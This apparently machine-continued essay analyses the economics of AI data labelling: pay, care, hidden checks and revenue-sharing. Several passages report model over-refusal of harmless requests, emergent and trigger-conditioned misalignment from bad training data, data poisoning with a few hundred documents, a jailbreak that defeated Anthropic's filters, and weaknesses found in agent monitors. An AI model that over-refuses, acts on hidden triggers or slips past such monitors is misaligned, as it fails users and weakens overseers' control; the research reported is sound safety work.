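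In a hypothetical example, preparing a dataset costs its seller $20,000. A good dataset saves the developer $100,000 in computing, a mediocre one saves $40,000, and half of all datasets are good. If the developer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers $20,000 for either kind, so the seller can't tell from the offer whether the dataset is good. The seller accepts because the offer covers the cost. A promise to pay more for good data wouldn't be credible, since the developer could always claim that the data was mediocre. On average, the developer gains $50,000 and the seller gains nothing.

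Suppose instead that sellers set their own prices, using a hunch about quality that is right 80% of the time. A seller who thinks the dataset is good expects it to be worth $88,000 and asks for that. A seller who thinks it is mediocre asks for $52,000. The developer turns down mediocre datasets, which are worth less than either price, and looks for good ones whose owners think they are mediocre. It gains $48,000 on each of these, but only $12,000 on a good dataset from a confident seller. About ten in 100 sellers will offer a good dataset for $52,000. If sellers could judge quality perfectly, the developer's advantage would disappear.

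He and colleagues don't let sellers choose how careful to be, but their first case suggests that sellers with that choice would skip worthwhile work. If another $10,000 of work could turn a mediocre dataset into a good one, the developer would gain $60,000, but the seller would still receive $20,000 and so wouldn't do the work. This looks like hold-up, but certifying the quality would also help here, because the seller could then charge for it.

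This explanation seems to fit a small archive better than a large vendor. Mercor's test on Qwen shows that a vendor can measure what its own data is worth. He et al. also include only one buyer. If Google and OpenAI both tested a dataset and bid for it, the price would probably rise. The seller can even be in the stronger position, as in *Selling Training Data* (2026), where a monopolist sells to a buyer who privately knows the quality of the data the buyer already has.

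The imbalance is more plausible for an individual data worker. The developer can measure how much a project improved the model, while the worker may not know who the client is. According to *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, exploitative prices eventually drive the best data sellers out of the market, which would hurt the developer too.

He and colleagues also offer a reason why some data is expensive. In their model, the fraction of tasks an AI can do is

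*z* = 1 − (*C* + 1)⁻ᵇ

where *C* is computing power and *b* is data quality. Raising *b* from 0.5 to 1 reduces the computing needed to do half of all tasks from 3 units to 1. For 99% of tasks, it reduces it from 9,999 units to 99. High-quality data is therefore worth vastly more to a developer at the frontier. This could help explain why a lawyer earns $400 an hour and a video labeller $16, although lawyers are also expensive everywhere else.

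### Care that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several parts explains why workers may have little reason to be careful, whatever their pay. Suppose a good judgement about a borderline refusal takes six minutes and is worth $3 to the developer, while a hasty one takes two minutes and is worth 50 cents. If the developer can't tell them apart and pays $1 for each, a careful worker makes $10 an hour for labels worth $30, while a hasty one makes $30 an hour for labels worth $15.

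Paying more per label doesn't help. At $2 each, the careful worker makes $20 an hour and the hasty one $60, so the reward for rushing doubles. An hourly wage removes that reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed wage assumes that people will put in some effort without a bonus, for example because they enjoy the work or take pride in it. If they are willing to spend six minutes thinking about a refusal, the best policy may be to pay them by the hour and not interfere.

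This theory predicts that pay will be flat, but not that it will be low, so it fits $400 an hour as well as $15. It also predicts less accurate work when a vendor combines an hourly wage with strict time limits, as some do, because workers who aren't paid for overruns again have a reason to rush. A vendor could test this explanation against hold-up by changing how workers are paid without changing how much they earn. If removing the time limits then improves accuracy on hard cases, the problem was what the vendor rewarded, not the workers' share of the gain.

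### Harm to people outside the contracts

There could be too little safety work even if everyone in the supply chain got a fair price. Suppose a second check on a batch of refusal labels costs $30, adds $20 to the developer's revenue, and prevents an average of $200 in harm to strangers. Society gains $190 from the check, but a vendor would lose $10 by doing it even if it received the entire $20. A single company that owned the whole chain would also lose $10, so it would skip the check too.

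In general, the industry buys checks until the last one adds as much to revenue as it costs. If *R*(*x*) is the revenue from *x* checks, *H*(*x*) the harm they prevent to outsiders, and *C*(*x*) their cost, the industry at its most efficient stops where *R*′(*x*) = *C*′(*x*). Society would want it to continue until

*R*′(*x*) + *H*′(*x*) = *C*′(*x*)

The earlier rule that a buyer gives little to an input with little effect on its sales adds to this shortage.

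External harm would lead a developer to buy fewer hours of safety work at about the same hourly rate, because a lawyer who could get $150 an hour for correcting contracts won't judge refusals for $50. Hourly pay therefore can't settle whether external harm is the problem. Evidence on how much checking developers buy would be more useful, particularly from before and after a law made them pay for harm to strangers. Hold-up and monopsony concern how the parties divide the gain, so they don't predict that such a law would close the gap by itself.

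### Plenty of willing workers

Ordinary competition can also keep pay low. A data worker's wage depends on what the next suitable person would accept, not on the total value of everyone's labels. Mercor claims a network of nearly five million experts, while a little over 30,000 people are active on its platform each week. Many of the five million are surely busy, unsuitable or no longer interested, but if one in fifty would take a given job, Mercor would have nearly 100,000 candidates.

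Data work pays more when fewer people are qualified to do it. Mercor, for example, has advertised $70 to $80 an hour for native Chinese speakers with an advanced law degree and at least two years of practice in China. Competition explains the wide range of pay for data work better than hold-up does, because rates roughly track what workers could earn elsewhere.

Each additional piece of similar data is also worth less. *Market Design for AI* (2026) makes this argument about content creators, showing that the value of another similar item falls towards zero as the supply grows. The millionth label on ordinary product reviews is probably worth much less than the thousandth, but labels on rare dangerous requests may keep their value for longer.

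Competition is a weaker explanation for the pay of the German worker who estimated earning $7 an hour, well below the country's minimum wage. That worker may need to work from home or may be unable to get another job, or the advertised rate may have looked acceptable before the unpaid hours began. In a competitive market, workers would know about those hours in advance and avoid vendors that required too many. Hidden unpaid time gives the vendor some of the power over pay that Dube and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk.

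### Comparing the explanations

Monopsony may hold down wages on small tasks, and at the same time developers may buy less safety work because some of the harm it would prevent falls on others. Giving vendors or workers a larger share of the gain would affect these two problems differently. Even owners of existing data rarely get such a share. Only six of the 73 deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) mention sharing revenue with contributors.

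| Explanation | Pay | Quality | Effect of a higher upstream share | Fit with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-up | Worsens after a specific investment | Too little specific training and care | More investment, if the reward rises with quality | Weak for large vendors; possible for workers who train unpaid |
| Monopsony | Below the value of the work | Too little work bought; care may not change | More people willing to work, if the money reaches them | Strong on Mechanical Turk in 2014–17; unmeasured for expert work |
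| Informed buyers | Same price for good and mediocre data | No reward for improvement | Little, unless the price reflects quality | Plausible for small sellers and individuals; weaker for Mercor |
| Unmeasured care | Flat, at any level | Hasty work under piece rates or time limits | Little, unless somebody can check | Good for hourly pay and timed tasks |
| External harm | Normal hourly rates | Too few safety checks | Helps only as far as safety raises revenue | Plausible for severe misuse; little data on spending |
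| Competition | Close to what workers could earn elsewhere | As much care as buyers can check and will pay for | Better pay, but not necessarily more care | Good for the range of pay; poor for hidden unpaid hours |

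## Whether lower pay produces worse data and less safe models

Low pay for data workers affects safety only if it leads to worse labels and those labels lead to a less safe model. Researchers have tested the first step for more than 15 years, mostly on small online tasks such as proofreading. They have tested the second by deliberately adding errors to training data. No published experiment seems to have tested both steps together by varying what people earn for judging a model's answers and then measuring how the trained model behaves.

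### More money for the same task

The best-known experiment on pay and quality is by Mason and Watts (2009), who shuffled traffic-camera pictures taken two seconds apart and paid people online to put them back in order. According to The Penn Gazette, there were three pay grades, and people on higher pay did more work but were no more accurate. The magazine describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy, but Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) report in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that Mason and Watts paid a fixed sum per task. If so, the result would be unsurprising, because a fixed sum per task rewards people for working faster rather than more carefully.

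Higher pay also didn't make workers feel better paid. In a survey after the task, workers in Mason and Watts' study named a fair price higher than what they had received, and those who were paid more named higher prices.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got better work by paying more. They offered 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk 50 cents to proofread articles with 20 planted typos. Some learned after accepting the job that they would get another dollar however well they did, and they found 1.3 more typos on average. Tripling the pay therefore raised the proportion of typos found by about 6.5 percentage points.

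Fear of rejection probably explains this. A customer on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, which leaves the worker with no pay and a worse record. When Ho and colleagues promised to accept the work of anyone who found at least one typo, people on the basic rate found 1.5 fewer typos. A worker who could lose $1.50 has more reason to read carefully than one who could lose 50 cents, just as a well-paid hourly worker has more to lose from a failed spot check.

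*DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) lists other studies with conflicting results. Higher pay improved quality in some, made no difference in several, and in one helped up to a point and then hurt. Ho and colleagues suggest that many of the experiments in which pay had no effect used easy tasks, or instructions so clear that workers already knew what the customer would accept.

Most of these experiments also don't measure whether higher pay attracts better workers. Ho and colleagues assigned people to pay levels at random so that better workers wouldn't simply pick the better-paid task. This is the right way to measure effort, but a developer that offers $170 an hour instead of $15 does so largely to attract experts such as physicists. The experiments therefore can't show how much quality a developer loses by offering a rate too low to attract them.

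### Pay that depends on quality

In the proofreading experiment, another group could earn the extra dollar only by finding 75% of the typos that other workers had found. This group also found 1.3 more typos than people on the basic rate, but its members earned an average of 97 cents each, compared with $1.50 each in the group that got the dollar unconditionally. A five-cent bonus had almost no effect. People also did not do significantly better when the bonus required them to find every typo that others had found, perhaps because some gave up.

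Ho and colleagues then tried a bonus for quality on other tasks.

| Task | Workers | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of a $1 bonus for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | Yes | 1.3 more typos found out of 20 |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 800 invited | Yes | More correct answers, even compared with a flat $1 rise |
| Reading handwriting | 220 | No | No significant effect |
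| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | No significant effect |

People transcribing speech got only about 75% of the words right on the basic rate, so they had plenty of room to improve. A bonus didn't help, apparently because they couldn't make out the other words. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus works only on tasks where more effort produces better results. Judging a model's answer about chemistry is probably such a task for a chemist, but not for someone who knows no chemistry.

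A newer trial found a smaller effect. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, had 307 people judge from 100 photographs whether building entrances were wheelchair accessible. Some could earn £3 on top of £4.50 base pay if eight out of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Those offered the bonus spent 27% longer on each picture and got 80.1% right, compared with 78.2% for those not offered it.

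The form of payment can matter even when the total doesn't change. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues found that payment schemes with about the same total cost led to differences in work quality and time spent. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Mechanical Turk workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting how others would answer. Paying for safety labels this way could be risky, since a worker who notices a danger that others miss would earn more by not reporting it.

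*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* reports a preference-labelling trial on Prolific that offered a bonus for passing hidden check questions. Well-chosen questions revealed careless work better than the usual survey method of telling people to give a particular answer. But the trial didn't compare different levels of pay.

### A cut in pay

Yin and colleagues found that the size of a bonus mattered much less than a change in it. Workers on Mechanical Turk did two short tasks of the same kind in a row, such as finding five differences between two pictures, and could earn a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents on each. When the bonus was the same for both tasks, its size had no detectable effect on quality. (Even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay of one cent, so everyone may already have been trying hard.)

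When the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4, people did worse on the second task. Their score fell by 0.62 differences out of five more than the score of people who had been offered 4 cents all along. Both groups could earn 4 cents for the second pair of pictures, so the extra fall came from the cut rather than the low rate.

This result fits Hart and Moore's idea that people who feel short-changed do perfunctory work, and it makes Mercor's pay cut for workers labelling Meta's data look riskier than it would from the old and new rates alone. But Mercor cut its rate by about a quarter, whereas Yin and colleagues cut the bonus by seven eighths and measured the reaction within minutes. Resentment might fade after a week, or the most resentful workers might leave.

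### Instructions, time and tiredness

Laux and colleagues found that better instructions improved accuracy much more than the bonus did. People who were told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help got 74.9% of the pictures right. People with detailed rules about steps, kerbs and handrails got 85.6% right and took 15% longer.

Part of that gap comes from the design of the trial. A researcher had decided the correct answers by applying the detailed rules, under which a ramp without a handrail doesn't count as accessible. Someone who had never seen the rules could examine such a ramp carefully and still be marked wrong. Similarly, in safety labelling, a data worker who doesn't know which chemistry questions a developer considers unsafe will mislabel some of them at any wage. Vendors that expect people to learn the guidelines without pay may therefore lose more accuracy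 than they would by paying slightly less for the labels.

None of these trials imposed a time limit like the five minutes a Telus worker might get for a long video. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading task, workers found 0.42 more typos for each extra minute they spent. This suggests that a tight limit would make the work less accurate, although careful people may both work more slowly and find more typos. A piece rate can also press workers to hurry. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) paid crowdworkers 25 cents to compare two answers, estimating that this would usually take no more than a minute. Someone who spent three minutes on a difficult pair would earn the equivalent of $5 an hour.

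Quality can also fall when nobody changes the pay. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the students went from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, as if on autopilot. The worst batches coincided with tests and deadlines at their university. Speed didn't explain the decline, since the students had done most of their speeding up before agreement dropped. (Agreement was 98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, but they may have been working side by side.)

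People seem willing to work for less time when the material is distressing. Annotators in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) put in less time when the text was toxic, and mixing in positive text eased the strain. This could leave a developer with too few safety labels even if annotators remain careful.

### Answers from a chatbot

A data worker can also pass the task to a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a chatbot. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed such answers, so some of the others may have missed them.

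These percentages are for researchers. For workers, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted to using chatbots for open-ended questions, and a 2023 estimate of 30 to 40% for crowdworkers who produce text. All these figures are for written answers. Nobody seems to have measured how often people consult a chatbot before choosing the better of two answers.

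Higher pay wouldn't necessarily stop workers from using chatbots to write their answers. Workers paid per answer save time by using a chatbot, however high the rate, and a bonus for well-written answers gives them another reason to use one. Hourly pay weakens the motive, unless the vendor also sets target times. Researchers in the survey mostly identified chatbot answers by their style or by implausibly fast completion, and neither method is reliable. Disabling copy and paste reduces chatbot use but doesn't eliminate it.

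A chatbot may well give a better answer than a tired worker. But if a worker submits a chatbot's answer, the developer is unknowingly paying human rates for something it could have got from a model for almost nothing. Chatbot answers also tend to resemble one another. If three workers ask the same chatbot about a borderline refusal, the developer mistakes the chatbot's opinion for agreement among three people.

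### When mistakes average out

Collecting three labels per item improves accuracy much more when the workers' mistakes are independent. If each worker mislabels 10% of answers and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes because they misread the same guideline or ask the same chatbot, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time and costs three times as much as a single label.

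Training can average out random mistakes even without a vote. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) added errors to preference labels for two tasks and measured how often the trained model's answers were preferred. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of errors lowered this score by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong, but did harm when the labels were completely random.

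A worker has to be very careless to produce so many errors. The paper on golden questions describes carelessness as guessing at random some of the time. When one answer is clearly better, a worker who guesses on one comparison in five will get half of those right by luck, so the error rate rises by only ten percentage points.

Laux and colleagues' bonus prevented about two errors per hundred labels. At ordinary error rates, removing that many errors from preference data would probably improve the trained model's score by less than two points. This estimate is rough, because judging doorways, the task in that trial, is very different from judging refusals. But pay would have to change error rates far more than it did there to have a large effect through random mistakes alone.

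Real datasets already contain many labelling errors. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to find labels that looked wrong in two public datasets, and reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, and 20% in a dataset of summaries. Training on the corrected labels improved the model more than training on the original labels did. Some of the reversed labels were probably right originally, so these percentages aren't exact error rates.

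Errors on this scale may also cause more sudden harm. If RLHF goes on too long, the language model's score can keep rising while its answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. In *AlpacaFarm*'s tests with simulated annotators, this happened when 25% of labels were reversed but not when 17.5% were.

Developers can correct for random errors if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which says that an error rate of 5 to 20% covers most real annotation, describes one such correction. Let *A* be the model's penalty (the loss that training tries to reduce) if the recorded label is right, and *B* the penalty if the label should be the other way round. With an error rate of *ε*, training uses

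((1 − *ε*)*A* − *εB*) / (1 − 2*ε*)

At an error rate of 10%, this is 1.125*A* − 0.125*B*. *A* is the true penalty nine times out of ten, and *B* is the true penalty the rest of the time. On average, the wrong penalty cancels out and exactly one true penalty remains. As the error rate approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero, because the labels contain less and less information.

This correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the chance of an error depend on the pair of answers, which seems more realistic for safety work. In the earlier example of a careless worker and a rare poisoning request, the labels on that topic are as uninformative as coin flips. Labels on similar requests might still teach the model what to do. If they don't, a low average error rate will hide the problem.

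### When mistakes point the same way

Consistent errors are more worrying, because a model can learn from them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-4o on wrong advice about a single subject, using 6,000 questions for each. A version trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more of this general misbehaviour than absurd ones, and spot checks are less likely to catch them.

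The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues trained another model, o3-mini, with an automatic grader that rewarded wrong answers. Rewarding wrong answers is closer to what a data worker does when marking a dangerous answer as the better one, but a grader that always prefers the wrong answer is much worse than a careless person. When models were trained on real data written by people, general misbehaviour appeared only if the trained models had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. For a model trained on insecure code, 200 good examples were enough to remove the misbehaviour.

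Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested how much bad data it takes to damage a model. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health and law, with between 10% and 90% of the examples correct. The paper contradicts itself about the results. The abstract says that 10 to 25% bad data badly damages the model's competence but not its morals, the results section calls both effects insignificant, and the conclusion says that both competence and safety drop dramatically. According to a caption in the results, moral behaviour got noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and it did not get noticeably worse in coding even then. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a data vendor that benefits if customers worry about data quality.

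Bad training data can also cause harm that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of them poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it did give some when the questions had a maritime theme, which was related to the harmful recipes. A user who mentioned being bored on a fishing trip got a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time. Deliberate sabotage is even harder to dilute with good data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 planted documents compromised small and larger models alike.

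*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of safety labels. Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on 465 pairs of answers, with labels based on an AI model's reading of each request. For one set of labels, the AI read the request once and used that reading for both answers. For the other, it read the request again with each answer, so its readings could differ. With labels from the single reading, the trained model wrongly refused 40.8% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, about three points less than with the other labels. There was no detectable difference in how often it refused toxic requests. This is an exploratory result from one model, but it suggests that better labels can make a model more useful without making it measurably safer.

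None of these experiments used a current frontier model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the studies of random errors mostly used smaller models. Developers presumably run similar tests on their newest models but don't seem to have published how much labelling errors affect those models.

### Ten steps at 95%

If mistakes in one step can ruin work done well in all the others, even a slight loss of care could be costly. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of production on this idea and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital, the expected value of the product is

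*Y* = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *B* is its value if everything works and each *q* is the chance that one step goes right. With ten steps that each go right 99% of the time, the product works about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, it works only about 60% of the time.

In this model the steps are complements. Improving one step from 95% to 99% adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success if the other nine are at 95%, but 3.7 points if they are at 99%. A developer that does everything else well therefore has more reason to pay for careful labelling.

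The O-ring model is clearly wrong about individual labels. If each of 10,000 labels has a 95% chance of being right, there is practically no chance that all of them are, yet AI models learn a great deal from data with far more errors. The O-ring model fits the stages of safety work better, because careful labelling achieves little if the rule behind it is bad. For example, someone has to write a sensible rule about poisons, labellers have to apply it to examples, a red-teamer has to find the cases it misses, and an engineer has to fix them.

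Some safeguards instead back each other up. Suppose a model complies with 10% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 10% of the resulting answers. Then 1% of the requests get a dangerous answer. If careless labelling makes the model comply with 20%, the figure rises to 2%. With a filter that misses only 1%, the same carelessness raises it from 0.1% to 0.2%. A better filter makes careful labelling less valuable, so the two are substitutes, like the two kinds of safety data in Tsoy's model. However, if the developer trains the filter on the same faulty labels, both may fail on the same requests.

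Experiments have tested only small parts of this. In Laux and colleagues' trial, people with both the bonus and the detailed rules did best, at 86.7%, and the bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people with the rules. This is weak evidence that bonuses work better with detailed rules. If about half the people with rules could earn the bonus, it added about two points in that group, hardly more than in the trial as a whole. *How Humans Help LLMs* concludes that bonuses and monitoring are complements, but it bases this on a theoretical model rather than an experiment.

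Evidence from training suggests that labelling and later work are partly substitutes. Wang and colleagues repaired a badly trained model with a small amount of good data, and a red-teamer could in principle have found the problem with the poisonous recipes. Red-teaming is more valuable when the labels are bad, as long as red-teamers think to try prompts that reveal the problem, such as a question about a fishing trip.

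### Where AI replaces people

Automation can make human care more important. In the O-ring model, if each of ten steps is done right 95% of the time, raising one human step to 99% adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance that all ten go right. If machines take over the other nine steps and get each right 99.9% of the time, the same improvement adds about four points. Human care stops mattering only when a machine takes over the remaining step too.

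Language models already do some of the labelling that people used to do, and low pay for data workers can't do much harm to those labels. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites studies in which language models labelled text more accurately than crowdworkers, and some in which they did better than experts. In 2022, Anthropic published a method that replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a model's. Lyu and Rahmani describe several newer methods, including OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards and deliberative alignment, in which a language model checks whether an answer follows written safety rules. People still write the rules, but the developer needs far fewer people to judge individual answers.

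AI labellers also make mistakes, which can be systematic. When Lyu and Rahmani had a model classify 200 requests, it failed to produce a usable result for eight, all harmful requests about self-harm. They also cite a study of two AI judges that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, but were strongly influenced by the order in which they saw the answers. Asking such a judge three times and taking a majority vote would hardly reduce this bias.

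*The Alignment Veto* (2025) shows how large such errors can be. A small AI judge had classified 218,901 answers from 26 models as refusals. A second check flagged 36.5% of them as probably not refusals, and people who reviewed a sample of the flagged answers agreed 89% of the time. The study's main finding still held with the corrected labels. A few hundred human judgements were enough to reveal the problem, which suggests that developers may need fewer but more careful human labels than before.

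Automation can also do part of a red-teamer's job. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to detect offensive replies, and found tens of thousands of them. This is a cheap way to repeat known kinds of attack many times.

People still find weaknesses that such tests miss. In early 2025 Anthropic built filters for Claude using training data that language models wrote from a list of rules. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to try to beat them, and within about a week four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge. One of them used a single technique throughout, so the low average success rate in the automated test offered little protection against an attacker who had found one method that worked.

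The direct evidence about frontier systems therefore concerns skilled testers, not labellers. In 2026 METR's staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, after examining each for three weeks. Nobody ran an automated tester for comparison, but both companies could have automated the search beforehand and had apparently not found these weaknesses themselves.

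## Arrangements that could raise upstream effort

The most obvious way to give upstream parties a larger share is to pay data workers a percentage of a model's revenue. This would probably raise their income more than the care they take in their work. If Anthropic had set aside 1% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 for 30,000 data workers, about as many as are active on Mercor each week, each would have received about $5,400. At that rate over a full year, the typical respondent in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, who earned $22,620 a year, would be nearly 50% better off.

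But each worker would get only $1 for every $3 million of revenue. A worker who values an hour at $15 would spend an extra hour on borderline refusals only if that hour raised revenue by at least $45 million.

### Royalties for smaller groups

A royalty on a single dataset gives each worker a much larger stake. If 100 people make a dataset and share half of what it earns when resold, each gets half a cent of every dollar. Karya, an Indian non-profit, promises royalties on resale and also pays more than the usual rates, according to Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*. The scheme is small. By July 2026, Karya had signed up more than 200,000 workers and paid $4.42 million in wages, an average of at most about $22 each. Royalties have also been low. Buyers prefer to own data outright, and it is hard to trace one person's work once a developer has trained a model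 on it.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde used their union's leverage to win a 25% share of revenue from AI deals. IP Helpdesk (2025) describes an Indian proposal that would make AI companies pay a fixed percentage of their global revenue into a pool for creators. Both arrangements raise incomes, but paying for work that already exists can't improve that work.

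*Enabling Fair Revenue Sharing for Data Providers in GenAI Systems* proposes another approach, which is to pay data providers according to their measurable contribution to a model's outputs. This is difficult because training sets can contain billions of items, and *Content ARCs* (2025) calls tracing outputs back to their causes at that scale an open research challenge. Safety labels might also get no credit, because a label that teaches a model to refuse a request about poisons contributes to an answer that earns little or nothing.

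*To Achieve Truly Generalist Models, We Need to Incentivize Collaboration*, a 2025 workshop proposal for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, suggests dividing revenue by a rule based on the Shapley value, which Hart and Moore used for the yacht. The shares would go to those who control data, model weights, computing power and access to users. Hourly data workers control none of these. Even if they were included, the formula would give them little if they were easy to replace. Suppose a developer and any one of nine equally good labellers can create $90 together. Each person's share is the average amount they add when all ten join in a random order. A labeller adds the $90 only by joining second, right after the developer, which has a one in 90 chance. Each labeller gets $1, and the developer gets $81.

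Royalties also make workers wait for their money. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) favours royalties partly because only the richest companies could afford to pay everyone upfront. Contributors could earn far more if a model succeeded, but someone who depends on this month's pay can't easily take the risk that it fails.

### Promises backed by future orders

A developer that can recognise careful work, but can't prove its quality in court, can promise a bonus for it. The vendor will believe the promise if the developer will want careful work again next month. Economists call this a relational contract. Jonathan Levin's "Relational Incentive Contracts" (2003) sets out a condition much like Klein and colleagues' rule for honest dealing: the future relationship must be worth more than the gain from breaking the promise today.

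Take a second check that costs a vendor $30 per batch and is worth $100 to the developer. The developer promises a $50 bonus for each checked batch and orders one batch a month. If it refuses to pay, it saves $50, but the vendor stops checking, and the developer loses its own $50 gain in every remaining month. Let *p* be the chance that the project continues for another month. Leaving interest aside, the developer pays as long as

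50 ≤ 50 × *p*/(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be at least one half. For a bonus *b* and work worth *v*, the condition simplifies to *b* ≤ *pv*. A bonus of $30, just enough to cover the vendor's cost, therefore needs only a 30% chance that the project continues.

The condition is much stricter if carelessness is hard to detect. Suppose that for only one batch in twenty, the developer finds out whether the vendor did the check. The bonus on that batch has to be $600 to cover the cost of checking all twenty. The developer gains an average of $70 per batch, so it will pay the $600 only if the project has about a 90% chance of continuing each month.

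This suggests that a developer that often ends projects without notice is giving up a cheap way to get careful work. A long guaranteed order doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a vendor that will be paid anyway has less to lose by doing a poor job. The Japanese carmakers avoided this by rewarding good suppliers with more business, which works only if the buyer can tell which suppliers are good.

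### Employing data workers directly

A developer could instead hire its own data workers. It would pay for their training in its rules on refusals, and it would have less reason to worry about a vendor leaking its plans. American data workers would gain the minimum-wage protection that contractors lack. Hopkins and colleagues list dispersed responsibility among the problems that AI supply chains create, and that problem should be easier to solve inside one company.

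But direct employment can make a promised bonus less believable, as George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy explain in "Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm" (2002). An outside supplier that doesn't get its bonus can try to sell the work to someone else, whereas an employer already owns what its employees have made and can keep it without paying. Ownership therefore affects the temptation to break a promise as well as how much each side invests.

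Developers also use vendors because their need for data workers rises and falls quickly. A company with a permanent staff of physicists has to pay them even when it has no physics questions. Hiring directly avoids the problem that arose when Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI and other customers left. But it doesn't make workers' attention easier to measure or give the developer a reason to care about harm to strangers.

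### Bonuses for hidden checks

If workers take too little care because no one measures it, a vendor can mix questions with known answers into their tasks and pay a bonus for correct answers. The cost depends on how well those questions separate careful workers from careless ones.

Suppose hourly workers would concentrate fully for an extra $3 an hour, and the vendor hides one check question in each hour's work. If careful workers get it right 95% of the time and careless ones 70%, care raises the chance of a bonus by 25 percentage points. The bonus must therefore be $12, and the vendor pays out an average of $11.40 an hour to get effort that costs the worker $3. With harder questions that careful workers get right 90% of the time and careless ones 40%, a $6 bonus is enough, and the average cost falls to $5.40. In general, if *c* is the cost of effort and *q* and *r* are the two groups' chances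 of passing, the average payment is

*cq*/(*q* − *r*)

Developers could try this now on ordinary refusals. It is less useful for rare and dangerous requests, because an expert has to write the questions, and useless for attacks nobody has thought of. The vendor can also save money by marking right answers wrong, so workers need a way to appeal or a grader who doesn't benefit from failing them.

### Paid training, notice and minimum rates

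Rules on pay and notice would address monopsony and hidden unpaid time, and would protect workers who invest in learning a project. In the earlier example, a worker spent ten unpaid hours on guidelines, and a promise of 25 hours at the advertised $21 would have been enough to make up for that time. Paying for the training would be simpler and might also improve the labels, since 87% of the respondents in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with target times thought the targets were often too short for accurate work.

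A minimum rate can even increase employment if the employer has monopsony power. An employer with 100 workers at $10 an hour may not hire another because it would have to raise everyone's pay. If the law sets a minimum of $15, the next worker costs only $15 an hour, because hiring one more no longer raises the others' pay. If the elasticity of labour supply is 0.1, the higher rate attracts about four more people, and the employer gains by hiring them if their work is worth more than $15 an hour. In a competitive market, the same rule would reduce employment.

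A minimum wage is harder to enforce when workers wait for tasks at home. Existing law doesn't seem to have solved this, judging by the few survey respondents who had worked out their pay with waiting time included. A useful rule would therefore have to count waiting, qualification tests and time spent beyond a target as working time.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity also want data workers to be able to bargain collectively without fear of breaking a nondisclosure agreement. People who rated Google's search results got their first raise through a collective campaign. Higher pay alone may not make workers more careful, but bargaining could also cover time limits and training, which seem to matter more for accuracy.

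### A common fund for testing

External evaluators need a different arrangement, because a percentage of a model's sales would give them a reason to keep quiet about its flaws. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose which evaluator tests each model. Evaluators would then have no reason to please a developer to win another contract.

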